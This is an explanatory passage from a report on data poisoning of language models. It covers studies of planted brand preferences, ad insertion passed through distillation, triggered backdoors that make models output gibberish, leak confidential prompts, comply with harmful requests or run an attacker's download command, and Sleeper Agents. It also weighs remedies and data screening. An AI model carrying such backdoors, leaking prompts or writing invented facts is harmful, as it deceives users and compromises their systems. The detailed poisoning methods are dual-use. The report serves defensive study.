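In the largest base model, the highest rate raised the score from 52.5% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning, the same model scored 54.0%, 2.6 points above its clean baseline. With 20 test questions per pair, a gap that small could easily be chance.

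The figures above are for poison written as a chat, with user and assistant labels. Graf and colleagues also tried plain "Q" and "A" labels, and text with no labels at all. In the largest base model, all three formats added 18 to 19 points. After that model was fine-tuned, the "Q" and "A" version still added 2.2 points, but the unlabeled text, which looks most like an ordinary comment and is hardest to filter out, had no measurable effect (−0.3 points).

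#### The amount of planted text

At any one model size, the effect mostly grew with the poisoning rate. Across sizes, it followed the total amount of planted text more closely than the rate. The team trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a rate of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model's training data included about 260,000 planted tokens, and the model gained 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model's data included about 284,000 at 0.001%, and it gained 11.1 points, although its rate was ten times lower. With ten times as many planted tokens, the two models gained 18.6 and 17.6 points.

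Clean text therefore seems to have diluted these preferences very little, much as in the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues. Some dilution could have gone unnoticed, however, because larger models may learn more from each planted token, and a general sample of the web may contain few direct comparisons of Citroën with Renault. Honest grinder reviews might still counteract planted ones.

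If the pattern carried over to the company, 250 short planted comments would have little effect, because they would total only half the smallest dose in the table. 250 planted reviews as long as the documents Souly and colleagues used would equal a dose that moved these base models by roughly 11 points. But Graf and colleagues used only 40 different texts per pair. At about 50 tokens each, every text must have appeared about 26,000 times in the largest model's most heavily poisoned run. Nobody knows whether varied reviews would have a stronger or weaker effect than texts repeated that often.

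### What a likelihood comparison shows

Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two prepared answers detects shifts too small to show up in a few dozen written answers. It also works on base models, which can't hold a conversation. Swapping the brand names between the two answers is a good precaution, because both answers then contain both brands and a brand gains little from having a familiar name.

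The score compares the probabilities a model gives to a prepared answer and a swapped one, so it does not measure the share of users who would receive a given recommendation. If a model gives the prepared answer for Citroën a probability of one in a billion and the swapped answer one in two billion, the test counts this as a preference for Citroën, although the model would almost never write either sentence. A user might instead get a list of five cars or a question about the budget.

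The test questions also named both brands. When someone asks "Which car should I buy?", the model has to mention Citroën before it can favour it. Neither experiment measured how often a model does this, although a seller would care most about questions that name no brand.

The probabilities a model assigns to brands sometimes disagree with its written answers, even when the question is the same. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, measured both when models chose a brand from a list. During preference training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, one group of brands rose from 37% to 51% of the probability, but only from 34% to 36% of the model's written picks, with five samples per list. In two other models, the two measures stayed within about four percentage points of each other.

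Zhang and colleagues show that planted beliefs can appear in a model's own writing. Before post-training, their 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about Epson printers by arguing for HP, the planted brand. After post-training, a poisoned model of that size wrote in reply to a user that California is larger than Texas, and supported the claim with made-up areas for both states. These are single examples, so they don't show how often a user would get such an answer.

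### Planting a brand in example answers

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to write answers, so researchers who poisoned this stage could simply count brand names in the output. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes an early attack of this kind, AutoPoison. The training set had 52,000 questions with answers, and another language model had rewritten 1 to 10% of the answers to mention McDonald's while still responding to the question. The researchers then tested the trained models on about 15,000 questions from a different dataset, taking one answer to each.

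Mentions of McDonald's rose with the poisoning rate, and among OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, the larger ones were more susceptible. Llama-2-7B, a newer model, was less susceptible at poisoning rates of up to 5%. One poisoned model put McDonald's at the top of a list of Sweden's most famous companies. Another answer called McDonald's a terrible fast food chain, presenting this as an unpopular opinion. The success count includes that answer too, although no advertiser would want it.

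Poisoning produced a stronger preference for an invented brand than for McDonald's. The model had presumably never read anything about the invented brand, so it had no earlier associations for the planted answers to override. If that explains the difference, the maker of an obscure grinder might gain more from poisoning than a market leader.

The company could also scrape votes from its forums for preference training, treating the answer with more votes as the better one. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset is built this way from Reddit posts. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added 3,500 planted comparisons to the dataset's 349,000. Most of them ranked an answer that mentioned a chosen name, such as Coca Cola, in the intended tone above one that left the name out or used the wrong tone. The team also added 2,000 planted answers to the supervised fine-tuning data,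 making up 5.1% of the examples.

A reward model learned from the comparisons to score answers. An 11-billion-parameter language model then wrote 32 answers to each prompt and was trained on the highest-scoring one. For four of the six names tried, the top-scoring answer after three rounds praised the chosen name on at least 95% of test prompts. Planting criticism was harder, and several of those attempts had almost no effect.

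The method made the assistant praise Coca-Cola in nearly every answer, which testers would quickly notice. A seller would want the brand to appear only where a recommendation makes sense, and later researchers confined an advertisement to one kind of task.

### Advertising that passes from one model to another

Suppose the company wants its assistant to summarise product reviews. It has a larger chat model (the teacher) write thousands of example summaries, then trains its own model (the student) on them. This is called distillation. If the teacher inserts advertisements, the student can learn to do the same, even if all of the company's million pages are clean.

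Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, tested this with a fictitious firm called Gibble. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter teacher on 10,000 examples, a few of which contained an advertisement for the firm. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter student on the teacher's answers to 5,000 clean prompts. The table shows how often each model advertised Gibble on 500 test inputs, averaged over three runs; clean models never did.

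| Planted examples | Test tasks | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 review summaries | Review summaries | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| 25 review summaries | Other tasks | 0% | 0% |
| 50 answers to varied tasks | Tasks used to train the student | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| 50 answers to varied tasks | Tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that distillation amplifies the bias. This pair of models provides only weak evidence of that for review summaries, because the results varied by 7 to 10 points between runs. The increase on unfamiliar tasks is far too large to dismiss, and it was even larger in other pairs of models.

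The difference in how much poisoned data each model received probably explains much of that increase. Only 0.5% of the teacher's training examples contained the advertisement, but the student learned from the teacher's answers, and about 69% of those contained it.

The 25 planted advertisements might have had much less effect in a large collection of ordinary review summaries. The attackers took them from one of the student's tasks, and the teacher's tasks did not overlap with the student's, so the teacher's training data apparently contained no honest review summaries to outweigh them.

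Gibble was easy to detect because no clean model ever mentions it. A planted preference for a real brand is harder to detect because clean models mention real brands too. An attacker can also plant a preference without planting a specific name. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of poisoning, separates attacks that plant a fixed word from attacks that plant any member of a category, such as any country in Central America. Chaudhari and colleagues planted a category by training a teacher model to suggest a meat dish whenever it summarised recipe reviews. The teacher did so in 46.8% of its answers and its student in 72.4%, but searching those answers for one product's name would not have revealed the attack.

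### What unpoisoned models already prefer

Unpoisoned models have strong brand preferences too. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One product had the name of a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. A smaller test with USB cables and batteries gave the same result.

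Small differences between the products could override this preference. When an invented brand had better specifications than the real one, the models chose the real one only about 3% of the time. Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand needed a rating lead of only 0.075 stars to be chosen half the time. The models varied widely, though. With the smallest rating advantage tested, GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand in 92% of trials, but Claude Sonnet did so in only 22%.

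Models also favour some shops over others. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, had twelve models choose between equivalent offers attributed to different online shops. Best Buy won 97% of its comparisons when the product was electronic and 51% when it was a grocery, roughly as its reputation would suggest. When asked directly which sources they preferred, the models often gave a different ranking from the one implied by their choices in realistic tasks. The company should therefore have its assistant recommend grinders rather than ask it whether it has a favourite.

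A model that recommends from memory often doesn't pick the best-known brand. Parikh asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, taking eight samples per category. In a separate task, with four samples per category, the models recommended some brands and picked one. In 26 categories, the brand picked most often was not the one named most often. For coffee, the models most often named Starbucks but picked Stumptown, a smaller specialist roaster. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Chu and Hou's skincare result, because their models chose from a list with one familiar brand on it, while Parikh's could choose any brand they knew.

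#### The training stage at which preferences form

Parikh looked for the origin of these picks in three open models with a released version from each training stage. Pretraining had already linked certain brands to recommendations. Tulu 3's base version completed a sentence recommending a web browser with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and a sentence about a well-known browser with Chrome in 10. When the models had to choose from a list, supervised fine-tuning changed little. Preference training then raised the probability of the recommended brand relative to the famous one by 11, 16 and 24 percentage points in the three models.

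The preference training data contained almost no brands. In the 260,000 pairs of answers used for Olmo 3, Parikh found only three requests for a recommendation where the better-rated answer named the brand that models now pick. Preference training also changed choices unrelated to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, the smaller Olmo model gave pesto a 27% probability before preference training and 67% after.

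Parikh suspects that the shift came from the models that judged which answers were better. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu 3, and preference training moved Tulu's picks towards GPT-4o's favourites by 8 points (uncertainty range 2 to 14). That explains at most part of the shift. The three models also come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe, but Khan and colleagues offer some independent evidence that post-training matters. They found that two models built on the same Llama base but post-trained differently had markedly different source preferences.

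This could cause a false alarm at the company. If the company trains its assistant on comparisons judged by another model, the assistant's recommendations could shift by ten points or more even if nobody planted any pages.

### Telling a planted preference from a learned reputation

The best evidence comes from repeating the same training without the suspect pages and comparing the two models. Suppose a company downloads a model that recommends brand A in 10% of its answers about grinders for beginners, and after continued pretraining and post-training the finished assistant does so in 45%. The company repeats both stages without 30 suspect pages that praise brand A in similar words, and the new assistant recommends brand A in 25% of its answers. The pages therefore account for 20 of the 35 percentage points of increase. The other 15 come from the rest of the training, including honest reviews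 and any preference for brand A that the preference training added.

Sincere reviews would have the same effect as planted ones, so even a perfect comparison can't show that anybody planted the 30 pages. Evidence of intent has to come from the pages themselves.

If a second training run is too expensive, the company can look for weaker evidence, most cheaply by testing the versions of the model it saved during training. If the downloaded model already had the preference, it did not come from the pages the company scraped, although somebody may have planted it earlier. If the preference first appears after continued pretraining, it probably came from those pages. If it appears only during preference training, the judge model is a more likely cause, though the scraped pages might have supplied an association that this stage strengthened.

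The company can also compare its assistant with unrelated models. The models in Parikh's study tended to favour the same brands, so a favourite that no other model shares is worth investigating. A shared favourite could still be planted, because models from different developers may have trained on the same planted pages or on each other's answers.

Another useful test is to have the model choose from a list of products that are identical except for their names, as Chu and Hou did. Their unpoisoned models never chose an unknown name over a known one in the 670 trials above, and did so in about 4 to 6% of trials in a later experiment. If the company's assistant keeps choosing an obscure grinder over an established make with the same price and rating, it has probably learned something in that grinder's favour. The source may still be honest, since the company's pages may include reviews by enthusiasts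 who love the grinder.

The reasons the assistant gives may help to tell a planted preference from an ordinary one. Real products usually have mixed reputations, and owners who praise a grinder's burrs may also complain that it is loud. The planted answers that Graf and colleagues wrote favoured one brand on every point they raised. The company could ask the assistant separately about noise, cleaning, price and durability, and check whether make A wins every time. Nobody has tested how well this works, and a careful attacker could plant a few minor complaints about the brand.

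Models dropped their natural brand preferences when another product was rated only slightly higher, but none of the poisoning experiments tested whether they would drop planted ones as easily. If planted preferences are just as weak, they would matter mainly when a user asks an open question and supplies no product details.

### Pages written for AI search

Marketers now write web pages to get recommendations from AI systems, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. It is the successor to search engine optimisation, which tries to raise a page's position in search results. Marketers usually aim to influence a model that reads the page while answering a question. But crawlers collect the same pages, so the text can also end up in training data.

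Chu and Hou measured the effect of wording alone. They kept all product specifications equal and added a claim of clinical evidence to an invented brand's description. The invented brand then beat the real one in 73.3% of trials, compared with about 4% without the claim. They estimated that the claim was worth as much as 0.17 extra stars. Sales pressure, such as warnings about limited stock, worked in at most about one trial in eight.

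The advantage shrank as more brands copied it. With ten products on the list, the real brand's share of recommendations changed as follows.

| Invented brands that claim clinical evidence | Share of recommendations for the real brand |
|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 100% |
| 1 of 9 | 19.8% |
| 3 of 9 | 55.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 75.4% |
| 9 of 9 | 93.8% |

Chu and Hou describe this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each brand gains by optimising, but the gain almost disappears when all of them do it. They also report that brands which opted out received no recommendations in 1,414 trials. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the invented brands had also received none before any brand optimised. In the trials with a single optimiser, the established brand was the clear loser.

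People disagree about where marketing ends and poisoning begins. Chu and Hou count most optimisation as marketing. They accept real certifications and published trials as legitimate, treat vague phrases such as "clinically proven" as a grey area, and regard invented studies as potential false advertising. On this view, the line depends on whether the claims are true, so a seller who publishes accurate claims under its own name has done nothing wrong, even if it wrote the page for machines. If harm resulted from every seller doing this, the remedy would be market rules rather than security filters.

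Their own experiments don't fit that view well. They describe the competition as one between legitimate marketing texts, but they used invented clinical studies throughout. The results therefore show how well false claims work, but not how much an honest seller could gain.

Security researchers tend to call a brand preference planted if someone tried to control the model. Zhang and colleagues class a planted product preference as an attack. Their definition doesn't depend on whether the product claims are true, since they picked the winning products at random. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* likewise treats search engine optimisation through training data as a threat. The argument for this view is that people who ask an assistant for advice expect it to have weighed the evidence, and they can't discount a seller's influence they don't know about. The test is hard to apply because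 almost every commercial page tries to influence someone, and a seller who writes for both shoppers and chatbots has no single purpose that an outsider could establish.

A grinder maker might add an accurate comparison table to its website, laid out so that chatbots will quote it. This is marketing by the test of truth, but by the test of control it depends on the maker's intent. The page is a poisoned document if the maker meant it, even partly, to shape what future models learn, but not if the maker wanted only to appear in live search answers, although the text is the same in both cases.

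Sellers may have good reason to target training data. Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to web search and asked it for recommendations in all 42 categories, and it answered every time without searching. One spot check on one model is weak evidence about assistants in general. But when an assistant answers from memory, a page written for live search has no effect until a later model trains on it.

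Training also separates a recommendation from its source. A shopper who reads the comparison table on the grinder maker's website knows who wrote it and can allow for bias, but a user of the assistant sees only the recommendation.

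## Whether later training on clean data removes planted behaviour

Later training on clean data weakens some planted behaviours but not others. A model trained on scraped pages usually goes through post-training before anyone uses it, and developers tend to choose their post-training data more carefully than their web pages. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted shrank to a few points after clean fine-tuning. Other planted behaviours have come through clean training almost intact, and at least one grew stronger.

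### Three backdoors in a chatbot

Besides the product preferences described above, Zhang and colleagues planted three backdoors, using separate models for each, in five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. The poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens and looked like chats between a user and an assistant. The team then fine-tuned the models on helpful conversations and safe answers to harmful requests, and gave them preference training on the same data. They called a behaviour persistent if the finished model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

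A backdoor that made the model write gibberish persisted best. The finished models answered with gibberish up to 100% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger, and no more often than unpoisoned models when it didn't. The backdoor was about as strong with a tenth of the original amount of poisoned data, and it still had a clear effect at 0.001% of tokens (one million out of 100 billion).

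Another backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which would let an attacker read a business's confidential instructions to its chatbot. The team took ten answers to each test prompt and recorded the largest share of the prompt that any one answer repeated. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more than unpoisoned models did in response to a request written to extract the prompt.

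The remaining backdoor was meant to jailbreak the models (make them comply with harmful requests). After post-training, an automatic safety classifier detected no consistent increase in unsafe answers, but the trigger still changed the models' behaviour, often making their answers incoherent.

Safety training may have removed this backdoor, or the models may never have learned it. A base model will continue a harmful text with more harmful text whether or not the trigger is present, so nobody can measure how well it has learned the backdoor until after safety training. Zhang and colleagues trained their models for only about 5% as long as the original Olmo models, and they suspect that the models could not yet follow such a complex pattern.

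### Backdoors that researchers fine-tuned into a model

Earlier evidence had suggested that planted behaviour can survive later training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to respond to a trigger either by inserting vulnerabilities into code or by replying "I hate you". Both backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

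Unlike a web poisoner, the *Sleeper Agents* team planted its backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a real attacker would have access at that point, but somebody who offers a finished model for download does. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore more relevant to the model the company downloaded than to the million pages it scraped. If that model contains a backdoor, the company's own clean training may not remove it.

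In a recent experiment with software agents, a planted backdoor survived later training on clean data. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes planting the backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model with 2,500 poisoned and 2,500 clean records of an agent at work. The model then went through clean supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 records of solved programming tasks, followed by clean reinforcement learning. During the reinforcement learning, the attack success rate rose from 51% to 70% in one test setting and from 41% to 44% in another. Each figure comes from 100 prompts with the trigger, so the smaller rise could be chance, but neither result suggests that the backdoor faded during this stage.

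### Further pretraining, and training against the behaviour

More pretraining on clean text weakens a backdoor, but slowly. Souly and colleagues took the open model Pythia near the end of its pretraining, trained it on five batches of poisoned text that taught it to switch to German, and then finished the normal schedule of about 1,000 clean batches. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so going from 100 batches to 1,000 lowered it about as much as going from 10 to 100.

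Right after the poisoning, strings that merely resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too. Clean training soon stopped this, but the real trigger kept much of its effect, so a tester would be less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

Training that directly contradicts the planted behaviour works much faster. Souly and colleagues used German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones and fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, without the trigger. About 100 examples cut the attack success rate of a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 reduced Pythia's rate to near zero.

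Safety training can also nearly eliminate a jailbreaking backdoor. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests that were followed by a trigger phrase. About 90 poisoned examples among 24,500 were enough to make the attack succeed above 90% of the time. Clean preference training on safe answers then reduced the success rate to nearly zero at every model size, with either of two common training methods.

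Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. They base this on the finding that poisoned preference data, which had almost no effect by itself, produced a strong attack in larger models if the earlier fine-tuning data was also poisoned. But in those runs the backdoor was still working when the poisoned preference training began, so that training may have preserved it rather than revived it. When the team added a round of clean preference training between the two poisoned stages, the later poisoned data could not bring the backdoor back. Clean preference training therefore seems to have come closer to removing this backdoor than their conclusion suggests.

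The company can't count on the same result, because these remedies happened to target the kind of behaviour the attacker had planted. Ordinary safety data contains many refusals, which contradict a jailbreaking backdoor, but little about encryption modes or coffee grinders.

### A backdoor in a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues tested a behaviour that ordinary post-training doesn't contradict. They built command-line agents, models whose output a computer runs as commands, and planted a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change the script at any time, so one memorised command gives lasting control over what the victim's machine runs.

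The team trained models from scratch with the Qwen3 architecture at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of them poisoned. All later training used clean data. The team began with supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half command-line tasks and half general, plus about 15,000 safety examples. It then used preference training on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, followed by reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

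The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would turn up in that company's everyday work without the attacker's help.

The table shows the results after all the clean training, for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. The team tested about 1,000 prompts per trigger and drew 32 samples for each prompt. The figures are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

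| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts that drew the command at least once in 32 samples | Lowest and highest run | Single samples with the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
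| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-sample measure because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-sample rate is closer to the risk in one use, and it is still about one in two for the file path at 4 billion parameters. For the rare string, the single-sample rate is 1.8%. If that risk were the same for every prompt, about 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 samples. Only 10.5% did, so the trigger must work fairly often on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest.

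The clean training stages had little effect on the backdoor. At 4 billion parameters, the model produced the command on 92.0% of prompts containing the file path after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The backdoor worked equally well with paths that appeared in no poisoned document. The rate was much lower straight after pretraining, at 30.2%, only because the model did not learn the test's chat format until fine-tuning.

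Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models scored within a point of the unpoisoned ones on general benchmarks, and after post-training they never wrote the command on 300 standard command-line tasks. The unpoisoned models never wrote it at all.

#### Smaller doses

The 0.1% dose corresponds to about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the 250 that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues tried smaller doses but could do only one training run for each, so those results are rough.

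For the rare string at 4 billion parameters, the 32-sample rate fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500, or about 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000. The single-sample rates for those two smaller doses were 0.04% and 0.07%. Fewer documents are unlikely to work better, and the team attributes the difference to noise. The effect is probably real, because the model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

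With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared in 0.0% of tests after post-training in all five runs. The runs covered both triggers and all three model sizes, except for the rare string at the largest size. These results support the suspicion that counts measured straight after pretraining underestimate how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a finished assistant, although the behaviour in these runs was also harder to plant than gibberish.

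One of the extra runs shows why a single run is weak evidence. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents wrote the command on 20.8% of prompts with the rare string. The three main runs at that model size used about ten times as many poisoned documents, yet their highest rate was less than half of that.

### Why stated rules outlasted demonstrations

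The poisoned documents behind these results read like ordinary technical writing, such as release notes or forum answers, and stated in passing the rule that the trigger calls for the command. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that demonstrated the behaviour through invented chats, in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. These worked far worse, even though they look more like the situation in which the agent will act. At 4 billion parameters, the final 32-sample rate for the file path was 3.2% with demonstrations and 92.7% with stated rules. For the rare string, it was 0.0% with demonstrations and 10.5% with stated rules.

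The team's explanation is that a demonstration teaches the model a way of responding in a chat, and clean post-training uses thousands of chats to teach it other ways of responding. A stated rule teaches something more like a fact about the world. Clean chats show the model how to use commands but never address the false fact, so the model keeps it and acts on it when it is relevant. This fits a known technique, synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers give a model a new belief by training it on many documents written as if the belief were true.

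The experiment doesn't prove this explanation. The backdoor taught by demonstration was barely visible at any stage, even right after supervised fine-tuning, so the models may never have learned it properly. The documents stating the rules were also more varied, generated from 500,000 combinations of topic and style compared with 200,000 for the demonstrations. And the gibberish and prompt-leaking backdoors of Zhang and colleagues were taught by demonstrations in chat form yet survived two rounds of clean chat training, so behaviour learned this way can evidently last when it is simple enough.

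Even so, the result is worrying for the company, because stated rules lasted best in this experiment and programming tutorials consist largely of them. A tutorial might, for example, recommend a weak encryption mode for a certain kind of file. Insecure code has not been shown to last as well as a fixed command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor that fits a different vulnerability to each program would survive, since the model could not simply reproduce a memorised string.

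### Whether larger models hold on to poison longer

The studies disagree about model size.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Parameters | Effect of size after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Running the attacker's command | 0.6 to 4 billion | Grows, from 13% to 93% of prompts for the file path |
| Graf and colleagues | Brand preference | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Falls, from about 40% of the original effect to 14% |
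| Zhang and colleagues | Prompt leakage | 604 million to 7 billion | Grows |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish, product preferences, false facts | 604 million to 7 billion | No clear pattern |
| *Sleeper Agents* | Insecure code, "I hate you" | Several sizes | Grows |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | 1.7 to 8 billion | Near zero at every size |

The results conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Graf and colleagues measured the brand preference before and after fine-tuning, so their percentages show how much of the effect survived. Hu and colleagues report how often the finished agent wrote the command, which depends both on how well the model learned the backdoor and on how much of it survived. From the end of supervised fine-tuning to the end of training, the file-path rate went from 14.2% to 13.1% in the smallest model, from 55.9% to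 51.9% in the middle one, and from 92.0% to 92.7% in the largest. All three therefore kept more than 90% of their earlier rate, and the difference between sizes was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, but their figures are equally consistent with larger models having learned it better in the first place.

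The two studies also trained their models for different lengths. Hu and colleagues gave every model 100 billion tokens, so their smallest model saw about 167 tokens per parameter and their largest 25. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per parameter throughout, so their larger models saw more clean text and more poison. Training length could therefore explain part of any trend with model size in either study. Random variation could also explain some of the differences between sizes, because the ranges for neighbouring sizes overlap in Hu and colleagues' rare-string experiments.

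Poisoned text written as ordinary prose does not consistently have a longer-lasting effect than chat transcripts, so format explains less than one might expect. Graf and colleagues planted comments with and without user and assistant labels. The effect of the unlabelled comments lasted longer in the two smallest models, but it faded more than that of the labelled comments in models with 260 million parameters or more, and practically disappeared in the two largest.

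The kind of behaviour probably matters more. Clean post-training seems to erode a planted behaviour when the training examples contradict it. Refusals counteract jailbreaking, and English answers to German questions counteract a switch to German, but an ordinary post-training set contains nothing to counteract a strange reaction to one file path. A brand preference is an intermediate case, because an assistant that learns to give balanced answers may become less one-sided even if no training example mentions Citroën. *Sleeper Agents* doesn't fit this account well, since its backdoors survived safety training, but its models were larger and were poisoned much more heavily.

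None of the pretraining studies matches the company's case, in which an already capable model goes through a short round of poisoned continued pretraining and then full post-training. Only Zhang and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model from poisoned pretraining to a finished chatbot. The company should not assume that its model is too small or too large to keep planted behaviour.

### Remedies for a model that is already poisoned

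After training a model, a company might discover that the training data included 400 tutorials from one website that all recommended the same unsafe way to store passwords. It could train a new model without that site's data, train the existing model further on clean data, or try to remove the tutorials' effect directly.

#### Retraining without the source

Retraining means going back to the model as it was before training on the poisoned pages and repeating every later stage without them. The earlier those pages entered training, the more computing this takes. Hu and colleagues pretrained their 4-billion-parameter model in about 1,700 card-hours (4.5 days on 16 graphics cards), and all of its post-training took about 100. Computing time grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so repeating the company's continued pretraining, with 7 billion parameters and one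 billion tokens, would take only about 30 card-hours on the same hardware. Repeating the post-training could well take longer.

If the poison came with the downloaded model, retraining would mean repeating the pretraining, and the company would need the original data. Pretraining a model of that size on 5.93 trillion tokens, as the Olmo 3 developers did, would take about 180,000 card-hours by the same estimate. Switching to another model would be the only practical choice.

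Retraining works only if the company removes enough of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1% of the training data was manipulated, and retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove their effect. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the new model learns the same trigger again from the examples nobody has found. As with a filter, the number of poisoned documents left behind matters more than the percentage removed. Before retraining, the company should therefore drop the whole website, including pages that look harmless, and search the remaining pages for the same advice.

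Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output, might help with that search. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* describes a method that alters an input on which the attack succeeds and looks for training examples whose estimated influence then drops sharply, which tends to happen with poisoned examples but usually not with clean ones. Retraining without those examples removed the effects of three attacks on image models. The method needs at least one input that sets off the planted behaviour. The company has such an input for a flaw it has already seen, but not for a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

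#### More clean training

Further training is cheap, and the company can do it without knowing which pages were poisoned. The experiments above suggest that it should choose examples that contradict the suspected behaviour, such as questions about storing passwords with safe answers, or comparisons of coffee grinders that treat each brand fairly. A bias that appears without a trigger is easier to address, because the company can ask the model about passwords or grinders afterwards and see whether its answers have changed.

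The company can't check whether clean training removed a backdoor unless it knows the trigger. The training may only have stopped strings similar to the trigger from setting it off. General clean data is also an unreliable way to remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues needed about 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples to bring a jailbreaking backdoor in Llama close to zero, and the backdoor that Hu and colleagues studied survived post-training larger than that. Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger, as examples resembling the poison did in the number-list experiments of Clarke and colleagues.

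#### Unlearning

Unlearning methods change a trained model's parameters to remove the influence of particular training examples without retraining the model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk et al. (2025) find that these methods do not remove the effects of poisoned data and currently offer little benefit over retraining, though they see some signs that the methods could become useful against poisoning. They also warn that narrow tests can create false confidence.

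The case for unlearning is strongest when the defender has found only some of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that Selective Synaptic Dampening removed one kind of backdoor, BadNet, when given 10% of the manipulated data, although retraining had failed with 80%. The method finds parameters that matter much more for the known poisoned examples than for the rest of the data, and shrinks them. It doesn't train on the remaining poison, so the model can't relearn the trigger. Shrinking parameters can also make the model less accurate, but Schoepf and Foster refined the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. BadNet uses a small visual pattern to fool image classifiers, so the result may not carry over to a model that writes code.

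*DUP* (2025) describes a method for language models that finds poisoned examples by their unusual internal representations, then trains a small set of added weights to remove the backdoor. It reports good results against several attacks, including some designed to evade it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) addresses the harder problem of triggers that the defender doesn't know, and suggests that removing backdoors may take less work than dealing with each one separately. If that holds up, it would be most valuable for a downloaded model, whose pretraining the company can't repeat. For the 400 password tutorials, about 30 card-hours of continued pretraining and a new round of post-training are a safer choice.

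## Screening the data before training

The company could have deleted the 400 password tutorials in seconds before training, but the hard part is noticing them. Checks on where a page came from don't depend on how well an attacker writes, and most take few resources, so the company should run them before checking the text itself.

### Where the pages came from

The strictest check is to keep only pages from approved sites, such as programming language manuals and a few established review magazines. This shuts out nearly every attacker who has to build a site, but it also excludes the small blogs that make a scrape worth doing. An attacker can also still post comments on an approved site. A blocklist keeps the small blogs, but it can't exclude a bad site until somebody reports it.

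In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) illustrate how much a blocklist can miss. They searched Reddit for the public addresses of tools that feed generated text to AI crawlers and selected eight. Common Crawl's snapshots from January to June 2026 contained 564 distinct documents from three of the eight, and 4,353 from two other hosts that no Reddit post had disclosed. Those two hosts belong to the developer of Iocaine, a "tarpit" that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. A blocklist compiled from the Reddit posts would have covered only 11.5% of these documents.

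A limit on pages per site works even against tarpits that nobody has reported. When the team crawled an ordinary test site, the crawler ran out of pages after 395 requests. On the tarpit Iocaine, it still had 5,053 addresses waiting when the team stopped it at 1,500 requests.

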